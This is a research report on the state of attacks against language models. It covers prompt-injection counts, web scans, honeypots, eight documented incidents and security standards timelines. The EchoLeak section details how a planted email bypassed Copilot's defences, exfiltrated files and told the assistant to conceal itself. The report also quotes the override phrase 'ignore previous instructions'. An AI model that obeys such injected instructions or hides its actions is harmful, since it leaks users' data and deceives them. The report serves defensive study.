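Shifat and colleagues labelled GitHub advisories by hand and found 18 that involved prompt injection. Of these, 13 also carried a label for excessive agency or improper output handling. If each advisory had been given only one label, with consequences taking priority, at most five would have been counted as prompt injection.

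OWASP's June report on agents also supports this. It treats prompt injection as the technique that connects most incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). OWASP links the technique to six of the ten categories in a separate list of risks for agents. Since prompt injection connects most incidents in one collection but rarely appears in another, the two collections probably differ in what they contain or how people labelled them.

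Labels and poor monitoring probably explain much of the gap. The sceptic could still be right, because nobody has published the number of attempts. OWASP's explanation also remains untested. If a low count is taken as evidence that defences work and a high count as evidence that the threat is real, no count could lower prompt injection's place on the list.

Some of those involved have a commercial interest in the outcome. The new sponsors that OWASP announced in September included F5 and WitnessAI, which sell protection for AI systems, and Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam. In OWASP's favour, it published the disagreement between votes and records, and the records helped to raise the ranking of misinformation, a risk that firewalls do little to prevent.

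Annual breach studies, such as those from Verizon and IBM, can't establish on their own whether targeted attacks on language models are increasing. They start from detected breaches, so they omit failed attempts, and they may record a breach that began with a prompt injection simply as a leak.

### Instructions planted on web pages

To count attempted attacks directly, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for instructions aimed at LLMs. According to SecurityWeek, its threat-intelligence experts looked for known injection patterns, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches.

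Most of the prompt injections Google found on web pages were fairly harmless. They included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to promote a site in search results, and even helpful guidance for agents. Malicious pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and some told AI assistants to delete every file on the user's machine. Google thought this unlikely to work and attributed most of the pages to individual authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

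A larger academic study gives absolute numbers rather than a percentage increase. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches partly by hand and partly by grouping similar ones. More than half were innocent, for example tutorials about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 matches were injections, found on 9,676 pages and only 285 hosts.

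About 8 in a million pages and one in 87,000 hosts contained these injections. The researchers call in-page prompt injection "widespread", which is true of the number of injections but seems overstated for the number of sites. An assistant that read 1,000 random pages from the archive would have less than a 1% chance of encountering one.

Site owners had planted 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that others had contributed, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. Many site owners use injections to defend their own pages. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to identify AI bots, and roughly 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. The most common template only instructed the model to return random numbers.

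A site owner who tells a visiting AI to ignore its instructions and leave is using prompt injection, because the instruction works against the intentions of whoever operates the AI. Most people would not call this owner a criminal, so a security vendor that reported all 15,387 cases as attacks would give a very misleading impression, even though its definition would be defensible.

Counts of planted instructions can also jump because a single site owner can add hundreds of injections by changing a page template. In the academic study, one site had 1,262 injections telling the AI to send users to a particular web address, and two sites had 1,463 requests for a story between them. Google's 32% increase could reflect many new attackers or a few who placed the same text on more pages. Counting malicious hosts would be a better way to estimate how many people are making these attempts.

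Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security vendor Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took them as a sign of organised tooling. This is possible, but people also copy jokes and advice from one another. In the academic study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, many of them pranks or attempts to keep bots out. Neither Forcepoint, which sells security products, nor Google, which sells AI assistants, found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though both have a commercial interest in the findings.

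Such campaigns are hard to find by searching for known phrases. A skilled attacker might write that "the finance team needs copies of all invoices at the following address", which contains none of the usual wording. Google's archive also leaves out the major social media sites. An injection sent to a company's email assistant never appears on the public web, and email is the more natural route for a targeted attack. Both scans found low sophistication partly because of where and how the researchers looked.

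To estimate the risk from what they found, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed pages containing injections. When models received a page as plain text, they complied in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models complied most often. When the page kept its structure, so that a model could see which text was a heading or a comment, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%. These rates are not negligible, but obeying a prank does the user little harm beyond producing a useless summary.

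### Decoy servers

Web scans find instructions placed on pages for any AI that happens to read them. To observe attackers who seek out LLMs, researchers set up decoys called honeypots. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy, so almost all its traffic is suspicious.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoys that imitated Ollama servers. Ollama is a popular program for running LLMs on one's own hardware. It doesn't ask for a password by default, and owners sometimes leave it open to the internet. A search service listed nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers. The researchers, from the Technical University of Denmark, ran two decoys in a commercial cloud and two on a university network from 29 June to 20 September 2026. None ran a real model. The simpler decoys gave fixed replies, while the others remembered earlier requests, did simple sums and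 repeated a phrase when asked.

The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses in 84 days, an average of 866 per decoy per day. Most came from automated programs checking whether a server was there, which version it ran and which models it offered. The researchers also recorded attempts to exploit the servers. Some visitors tried to alter the list of models, reach private files, install cryptocurrency-mining software or exhaust the server's resources. Others tried to inject prompts or extract information from the supposed model.

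The total number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while the typical address sent two or three. About 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. This could mean there were many small operators, or that a few large ones spread their scanning over many addresses.

Persistence does not show that an attack is targeted either. In about two thirds of address-decoy pairs, the address sent the decoy more than one request, and the median gap between requests was only a few minutes, as one would expect from a program working through a checklist. A few addresses kept probing for nearly the whole period, but a program can do that without anyone choosing the victim.

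An earlier decoy project, HIVE-AI, provides a rough comparison. Elzer and colleagues report that it recorded 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days at a single site, or 834 a day. This is close to the Danish figure of 866, but the similarity isn't evidence that attacks have held steady, because HIVE-AI imitated five services instead of one and the Danish total includes every request, however harmless.

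Decoys are in one respect well suited to testing OWASP's defence effect, because they have no defences to keep the numbers down. Injection attempts made up a minority of the traffic, but this gives the sceptic only limited support, because an open Ollama server is a poor place to look for indirect injections. Somebody who can already use the model without a password has little need to trick it. The thief usually wants the server's computing power, and there is no inbox or customer files to steal.

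Decoys of this kind also can't reveal much about targeted attacks. They belong to no named company, hold nothing valuable and do no work that a spy could observe. To attract a targeted attacker, researchers would need something like an email assistant at a believable firm, with documents worth stealing and enough history to seem real to an attacker who looked into it. The Danish team had no product to sell. It published its code, so others could build on the design.

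### Direction and size of the trend

Only Google's scan measured the same thing at two different times. OWASP's collection of records is its first, and the academic scan and the decoys each cover a single period. Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time in three years that OWASP had enough data to influence the list, which suggests that the number of reports has grown. As with CVE records, though, that growth could come from better reporting rather than more attacks.

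Google's figure does suggest that malicious pages are growing faster than AI use. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US firms using AI grew by about 22% in eight months, or roughly 8% per three months. Malicious pages rose by 32% in three months, so the number per firm using AI rose by over a fifth. If that pace continued, malicious pages would triple in a year. However, the figure covers only one three-month interval and the total may depend on a few sites, so a yearly forecast based on it would be little better than a guess.

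Opportunistic attempts to attack LLMs are therefore real and probably increasing, though from a small base on the public web and with mostly crude methods. The evidence neither shows nor rules out growth fast enough to justify the larger forecasts. It doesn't establish a trend in targeted attacks, because web scans and anonymous decoys mostly miss them and OWASP's records don't separate them from other failures.

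## Documented attacks on deployed systems

Web scans and decoy servers mostly miss attackers who choose their victims. Individual cases help fill that gap, because investigators can often work out who carried out an attack and whom it hurt. Eight cases that became public in 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. The comparison covers who found each attack, whether anyone used it against real victims, whether the attacker chose those victims, and which safeguard was missing. Attacks carried out only by researchers count as demonstrations, and those by real attackers count as opportunistic or targeted.

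### Stealing files with an email

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal a company's files by emailing one of its employees. The attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an employee's mail and documents to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack (CVE-2025-32711).

Before answering a question, Copilot retrieves mail and documents that seem relevant, which can include email from outsiders, and adds them to the text the model reads. If an employee asked about a project and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email, the instructions in it could make Copilot collect confidential details from the employee's other files and put them in a web address in its answer. Whoever controlled that address would receive the details as soon as the employee's computer requested it.

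Microsoft had defences at several stages, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier looked for injections in incoming text, so they worded the email as an ordinary request to its human reader. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in a less common format. The employee would still have had to click a link, so the researchers used an image, which the browser loads automatically. The browser refused images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

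Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open or click anything. The employee still has to ask Copilot something that brings up the email, so an attacker would have to guess what employees ask about.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit agents' memory, nevertheless describes EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration from a production environment". Reddy and Gujral's title invites this misreading by calling EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but no victim is known, and Reddy and Gujral also write that the private disclosure prevented harm.

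The underlying mistake was putting an outsider's email and a company's confidential files into the same request, with a way for data to get out. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to controls already in NIST's general security catalogue, such as least privilege and limits on the flow of information. This is easier to do in hindsight, since a company could have given every employee only the access they needed and still not have realized that an incoming email could use that access.

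### The same pattern in other products

Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. These attacks all depend on the combination in Gartner's "no-go zone": private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

GeminiJack, the leak from Google's workplace search, closely fits this pattern. In 2025, the security company Noma showed that the search could gather data from a company's mail and files, then send it out through an image request. This case also has no known victim.

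In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published an attack on agents that use GitHub's tool server. GitHub hosts public and private software projects, and the server lets an agent work on both. Anyone can file a problem report on a public project. The researchers hid instructions in such a report, and when the project's owner asked an agent to look through the open reports, it copied information from the owner's private projects into the public one. The agent used a normal feature and had permission for every step, so GitHub had no faulty code to correct. Restricting the agent to one project at a time would have stopped the leak.

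Researchers can produce demonstrations like these quickly. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) describes a project that documented more than two dozen new vulnerabilities in AI coding assistants in August 2025 alone. In some assistants, an attacker could run code on the user's machine or plant instructions that stayed in the agent's long-term memory. Some findings concerned Amazon's coding tools. AWS's response, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), points out that the user had to have a chat open and deliberately access a malicious file. These conditions make an attack less likely, but people often use coding assistants to look through unfamiliar files.

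### Tampering with the tools

By then a real attacker had already compromised Amazon Q. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains how the destructive prompt got into the July 2025 update. Part of the extension's build system held an access token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

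The security company Koi, in an article reposted by Digitpatrox, adds that the code would have started the agent with all confirmation requests switched off, so the agent would have deleted files without asking. According to Koi, the bad version was available for five days and over a million developers had the extension installed, though some may not have updated to it.

A syntax error kept the attacker's code from running, and AWS says that it changed nothing in any customer's systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the code as "inert" and gives it a medium severity score of 5.1 out of 10. That assessment is fair for the code as released, but it greatly understates the weakness behind it. Had the attacker corrected one error, the same token and release process would have delivered a working command to delete files. An analyst who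 counted only high-severity records would miss one of the few cases in which a real attacker got a malicious prompt onto users' machines.

The Amazon Q attack is hard to classify as targeted or opportunistic. The attacker chose the product, and the prompt was meant to shut down AWS servers, so Amazon was arguably the target. But the files and servers at risk would have belonged to whichever customers had installed the update, and for them the attack was opportunistic.

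In September 2025 Koi found what it calls the first malicious MCP server (a program that gives agents an outside tool) in the wild. It posed as the integration for a commercial email service. It sent messages correctly but secretly copied each one to an address the attacker controlled. Real users had installed the package, so the attacker probably received their messages, though Koi could only estimate how many organisations were affected.

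The model wrote and addressed each email correctly, but the package then added another recipient. A company using the most injection-resistant model available could still have leaked every message its agent sent. The missing safeguard was an ordinary check of who had published the package and what changed in each new version.

### Stolen access to models

Some thieves only want to use a model at someone else's expense, or without the restrictions that come with an account in their own name. Microsoft described such a scheme in a civil complaint filed in federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and made public the following month. It alleged that a group had collected Microsoft customers' keys to OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud service, written software that used the keys and got around the content filters, and sold access to others. Microsoft said the group had found exposed keys on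 public websites, which suggests that it took whatever keys it came across. A complaint is one side's account, but the lawyers who file it have to be ready to support it with evidence, a requirement that doesn't apply to most security companies' blog posts.

The victims of the OpenCode leak are easier to identify. They are the users who reported unauthorised charges, and nothing suggests that anyone had singled them out. Better secrecy would have helped in both cases. For OpenCode's users, a spending limit or a quicker way to cancel keys would also have reduced the loss after the theft.

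Stolen access can also be used to copy a model. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an automated summary of a news report, says that companies accused of copying Anthropic's models used stolen credit cards, illegally obtained keys and large networks of fraudulent accounts.

### Copying a model through its own service

Developers routinely make smaller versions of their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Secretly distilling a competitor's model is an attack called model extraction.

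Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of carrying out such attacks on its Claude models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that manage large numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another.

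A single request cannot reveal such a campaign, because a question about data analysis looks the same whether it comes from a student or from a company that plans to ask tens of thousands of variations and train on the answers. Anthropic therefore looks for repetition across accounts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

In September, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If all of these accounts were active on the peak day, they averaged around 850 requests each, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A limit on requests per account might catch this, but it could also catch honest customers whose coding agents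 work all day.

Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives details for individual companies. Alibaba's operators allegedly added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, because reasoning is especially useful for training. Moonshot passed about 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Some conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek rerouted in this way contained sensitive information, according to The Straits Times, so these customers were also victims, although nobody had specifically targeted them.

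Zhipu, another of the seven companies named in September, reportedly first targeted the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, then moved to the older Opus 4.6 when Fable's defences proved too difficult. Better protection made the attacker switch targets rather than stop, as would be expected from the economics of other attacks.

The reported numbers rose sharply during the year. Moonshot's went from 3.4 million exchanges in the February report to more than 23 million for May to July. DeepSeek's went from 150,000 to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. The February figures are undated, so a growth rate can't be calculated, and Anthropic had been building better detectors in the meantime. DeepSeek's later total also includes rerouted customers, whose questions were not written for extraction. Alibaba's figure was 28 million in June, as reported in *Anthropic Accuses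 Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The later figure of 151 million may well include some or all of those, so adding the two could count the same exchanges twice.

The accusations are harder to assess because Anthropic describes its evidence without publishing the underlying data. It says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. OpenAI has given the accusations some support. Just Security reports that it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

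OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also favours restrictions on chip exports to China and argues in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. That gives it a reason to call the campaigns "attacks" when a critic might call them breaches of its terms of service. Still, the fake accounts are hard to explain as normal use, and the choice of target isn't in much doubt, because a company that wants to imitate Claude has to get its answers from Claude.

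### How the cases compare

| Case and year it became public | Found by | Used on real victims | Victim chosen | Missing safeguard | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub tool server, 2025 | Invariant Labs | None known | Not applicable | Access to only one project at a time | Demonstration |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Aim Security | None known | Not applicable | Separation of outside mail from internal files | Demonstration |
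| GeminiJack, 2025 | Noma | None known | Not applicable | Separation of untrusted documents from private data | Demonstration |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | AWS, by its own account | Reached users but failed to run | No | Narrow token permissions and a check before release | Opportunistic |
| Email package, 2025 | Koi | Probably, number uncertain | No | Checks on the publisher and on new versions | Opportunistic |
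| Azure keys, 2025 | Microsoft | Yes, according to its complaint | No | Keys kept off public websites | Opportunistic |
| OpenCode keys, 2026 | OpenCode | Yes | No sign of it | Spending limits and quick cancellation | Opportunistic |
| Extraction from Claude, 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, according to Anthropic | Yes | Identity checks that link related accounts | Targeted |

Three of the eight cases are demonstrations, four are opportunistic and one is targeted. These proportions depend heavily on what counts as one case. If each of the seven companies that Anthropic accused in September were a separate case, targeted attacks would be the largest group, with seven. If each coding-assistant flaw from August 2025 were counted separately, demonstrations would outnumber everything else.

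The methods show a more reliable pattern. In all three demonstrations, a stranger's text tricked a model into revealing private data. In the cases with probable or reported victims, attackers instead used stolen keys, a fake package and fraudulent accounts. The closest case to an injection by a criminal, the Amazon Q prompt, arrived through a tampered update. This is roughly what one would expect if attackers prefer familiar methods that are already profitable. It could also mean that successful injections are the attacks victims are least likely to notice, since the visible sign of EchoLeak would have been a broken image on the employee's screen.

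The best evidence of a change between 2025 and 2026 is the growth in the reported scale of targeted extraction, though the practice wasn't new in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the year before. There also appears to be a shift from demonstrations to real attacks, since all three demonstrations date from 2025 and both 2026 cases have victims. But the 2026 cases were easier to document because somebody had complained of harm, and researchers kept finding flaws that year. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), for instance, disclosed in June that opening a malicious project in Amazon Q could run an attacker's commands if the user agreed to trust the project.

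That growth gives little support to the forecasts of targeted attacks on ordinary companies. An AI developer is an unusual victim because the attacker wants the model itself. Sending one carefully written email to a ministry's AI assistant in order to spy on the ministry is a very different kind of attack, and none of the eight cases is a confirmed example.

### Who publishes and who keeps quiet

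Published cases are a biased sample of attacks. Researchers build their reputations by publishing flaws, and security companies attract customers that way. A bank whose documents are stolen through its AI assistant gains very little from disclosing the theft and may face lawsuits.

Unequal disclosure can greatly distort the public record. Suppose researchers carry out 10 demonstrations in a year and publish nine, while criminals carry out 100 successful attacks and the victims disclose five. The record would show nearly twice as many demonstrations as attacks, although attacks were ten times as common.

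OWASP's periodic lists of exploits have the same bias. OWASP (2025) states that its list for the second quarter of 2025 includes both documented exploits and vulnerability research, and it asks readers to submit cases they know of. The equivalent list for 2026 has six selected cases and again combines incidents with technical disclosures, according to OWASP's summary. The first list of 2026 runs to 11 April and the second begins on 1 April, so a case from early April could appear in both.

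Some of the entries aren't attacks on LLMs. The 2025 list includes a scam that used a faked voice against banks. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a breach of Mexican government agencies, which exposed roughly 150 gigabytes of data, as one of the most significant cases in the first list of 2026. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to research their targets and develop exploits, so the breach isn't evidence about attacks on LLMs themselves.

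The bias also affects which targeted attacks become known. Anthropic can see all the traffic to its own models, employs people to look for extraction, and has commercial and political reasons to publicise what they find. Few companies that only use an email assistant have any of these. If someone had used a flaw like EchoLeak against a chosen company before Microsoft fixed it, the company might not have known, and Microsoft's statement that it had no evidence of exploitation would still have been true.

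## How long security standards have taken to appear

Most of the safeguards missing in the eight documented attacks, such as narrow permissions and checks on new software versions, were in general security catalogues before anyone deployed an LLM. Security bodies have been slower to explain how to apply these safeguards to LLMs and agents. OWASP's volunteers published the first list of LLM risks in 2023, and governments followed with voluntary guidance. The European standard meant to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is still a draft, and NIST's planned controls for agents have not reached the draft stage.

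ETSI is a European standards body that began in telecommunications and now also covers cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC is a partnership of two European bodies that write standards for most other industries. The table shows the main documents as they stood in early November 2026. A dash means there was no separate public step or no clear date for one.

| Body | Document | Kind | Start of work | First draft | Final text | Covers LLMs and agents? |
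|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Top 10 for LLM applications | Community list | May 2023 | — | August 2023; new editions November 2024 and August 2026 | LLMs, and the permissions of agents |
| NIST | Attack taxonomy, AI 100-2 | Voluntary guidance | — | March 2023 | January 2024; new edition March 2025 | LLMs; a draft of November 2026 focuses on agents |
| NIST | Secure development practices, SP 800-218A | Voluntary guidance | October 2023 | April 2024 | July 2024 | Development of LLMs |
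| UK government | Code of practice for AI cyber security | Voluntary guidance | — | May 2024 | January 2025 | AI in general, including LLMs |
| ETSI | EN 304 223 | Formal standard | — | April 2025, as a technical specification | January 2026 | AI in general, including LLMs |
| OWASP | Top 10 for agentic applications | Community list | — | — | December 2025 | Agents |
| OWASP | Agent Control Standard | Community specification | — | — | Announced September 2026 | Agents |
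| ISO/IEC | 27090 | Formal standard | — | 2025 | Still a draft in 2025 | AI in general |
| CEN-CENELEC | prEN 18282 | Intended harmonised standard | October 2024 | May 2026 | None yet | High-risk AI systems only |
| NIST | Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary guidance | February 2025 | December 2025 | None yet | AI in general |
| NIST | Control overlays | Control overlay | August 2025 | None; outline in January 2026 | Planned for 2027 | LLMs third in the series, agents last |
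| NIST | Practice guide on agent identity | Voluntary guidance | February 2026 | None yet | No date | Agents |

### NIST's taxonomy and profile

NIST's longest-running work on the subject is AI 100-2, its catalogue of attacks. NIST released the first draft on 8 March 2023 and took comments until 30 September, according to Mitchell's *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing 'adversarial machine learning'* (2023). The first edition followed in January 2024, ten months after the draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) dates the current edition to 24 March 2025, two years after the draft.

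On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition under a new number, SP 2400-102. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agents, which now have their own index. The draft came 18 months after Invariant Labs showed how a stranger's problem report could make an agent leak its owner's private projects.

NIST has allowed 39 days for comments on the draft agent edition, compared with 206 for the 2023 draft. NIST published the first edition about three months after the earlier comment period closed. If it takes the same time again, the agent edition will be final around March 2027.

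The Cyber AI Profile is at an earlier stage. ClearanceJobs' *NIST releases new AI cybersecurity framework* (2025) dates the concept paper to February 2025 and reports that more than 6,500 people contributed through a "community of interest". NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Only one of the profile's three parts, on securing AI systems, deals with attacks on LLMs. The other two cover using AI for defence and defending against attackers who use AI.

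NIST's next step after a preliminary draft is an "initial public draft", which it planned to release in 2026. In April, NIST was still asking for views on what that draft should contain, in a discussion paper (NIST, 2026). The project's renamed web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists three working sessions in April and May. NIST appears not to have released the initial public draft by early November. It could still meet its target, but a final version before 2027 is very unlikely.

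### The control overlays

The overlays should be more useful than the profile to a company deciding what to install, because they specify individual controls. They draw on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, explains the method. NIST matches the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls in the catalogue that would counter them. It identifies the controls that an organisation should already have if it meets NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. Then it adapts the selected controls to a particular use of AI.

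Least privilege, for example, is already in the baseline. The outline adds that users, services, models and data pipelines should each have only the access they need. An equivalent entry for the email assistant might allow it to read the inbox of the employee who asked for a summary, but not the finance director's.

NIST plans five volumes. The first covers the method, and the next four cover predictive AI (models that forecast or classify), generative AI, controls for AI developers, and agents, in that order. Guidance on predictive models will therefore come out before guidance on chatbots. This may be because researchers have studied attacks on predictive models for longer, which makes the method easier to test on them. The agent volume may also have to wait for the new taxonomy, since NIST needs a list of attacks on agents to match with controls.

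The schedule has slipped twice. NIST (2025) released the concept paper on 14 August 2025 and aimed to publish a draft for the first use case early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began that October. Instead, NIST released the outline on 8 January 2026, with only a sample of the controls. NIST then aimed to publish drafts of the first two volumes in the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended on 30 June. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST's project page as updated on 20 October, lists neither draft, and its latest news item is about the project's new name.

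NIST intends to finalise all five volumes in 2027, "pending available resources", so the date is not firm. That condition doesn't specify how much money or how many staff the project would need.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST has already begun some work on agents. In January 2026 it published a request for information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026). It asked about new risks that come from the model inside an agent, and set aside the flaws that agents share with other software. In February, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes it as a programme to develop standards and guidance on how agents work together, prove their identity and stay secure.

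Nine months later, the initiative doesn't appear to have produced a finished standard. The most concrete result comes from a NIST project on agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the project's February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October.

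Under these principles, every agent has its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person steps in when the stakes are high. The agent's permissions stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and it can't alter the log of its actions.

An email assistant built on these ten principles would use its own short-lived credential instead of an employee's. If a stranger's email led it to try to forward a contract, a separate program would apply fixed rules to decide whether to allow it. This addresses the confusable-deputy problem directly, but the principles so far exist only as a blog post, and NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet all of them. A practice guide with worked examples is supposed to follow.

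The October incident practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) are also finished, but their central definition omits prompt injection.

MeriTalk reports that, besides revising SP 800-61, NIST wants its guidance to cover incidents involving training data, models, agents and the supply chain, and to examine how companies should keep logs. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, which was open for comments until 25 September 2026. The draft covers the computing environment in which models run, so it would do little to help a company whose AI assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email.

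NIST's future advice on attacks against agents will be spread over at least four projects: the taxonomy, the overlays, the identity guide and the revised incident guidance. A company that wants to know what to require of an agent will have to combine them itself, and the overlay that would help most is the last in its series.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP published the first edition of its main list of LLM risks in August 2023, the second in November 2024 and the third in August 2026. The interval between editions grew from 15 to 21 months, which may be partly due to the work of adding thousands of incident and vulnerability records to the experts' votes.

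In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents. If that list is counted with the main ones, the intervals between lists are 15, 13 and 8 months, and OWASP has been publishing faster. Counting it seems fair, because volunteers who might have revised the main list sooner had this one to write. The first edition of the main list had also covered part of the subject, ranking excessive agency eighth well before most companies used agents.

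In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The document is meant to extend OWASP's advice on agents towards "runtime enforcement", meaning controls that software applies while the agent is working. Despite its name, it comes from a community project rather than a formal standards body, so following it gives a company no presumption of conformity with a law.

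### Britain's code and the ETSI standard

The fastest route to a formal standard began in London in November 2023, when the NCSC, CISA and agencies from other countries published joint guidelines on developing AI securely. The British government followed with a draft code of practice in May 2024 and a final, voluntary code in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. One requirement is that an AI system have only the permissions it needs on other systems. This applies to agents, though few companies used them at the time.

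The government then took the code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The main difference between the two is that national standards bodies vote on a European standard but not on a technical specification. The European standard appeared 20 months after the draft code.

ETSI probably moved quickly because it started with a finished text that had already been through public consultation. Companies also had less reason to contest the wording, because EN 304 223 is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

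### The standard for the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data and models, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection isn't listed by name, though it arguably counts as an input designed to make a model err.

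High-risk uses include hiring, credit decisions and some critical infrastructure. An assistant that ranks job applications would probably count as high-risk, but one that summarises office mail normally would not. Even a perfect standard for Article 15 would therefore not cover most LLM applications.

The cybersecurity standard for these duties is prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a draft. DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a project entry from the German standards institute, gives 2 October 2024 as the start of work, while a second entry from DIN (2026) gives 5 November. According to the second entry, the standard will provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal. Community lists and statements of principle mostly lack such criteria, and writing criteria takes longer than naming a risk.

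In May 2023, the European Commission originally asked CEN-CENELEC to deliver its AI Act standards by 30 April 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), countries and interested organisations could comment on the draft cybersecurity standard from 15 May to 14 July 2026. This public enquiry began more than a year after the finished standard was due.

CEN-CENELEC had already changed its rules to save time. Its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that an AI Act standard can skip the final formal vote if its enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, so the first version may come out with known objections unanswered. That risk is a good reason for CEN-CENELEC to call the measure exceptional and temporary.

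CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a related standard on quality management, entered its enquiry on 30 October 2025 and has a publication date of 31 January 2027, 15 months later. If prEN 18282 takes as long from the start of its enquiry, it will appear in August 2027. It will give a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, citing the missing standards as one reason. According to the National Law Review, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses, 16 months later than planned,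 and on 2 August 2028 for the products, 12 months later than planned.

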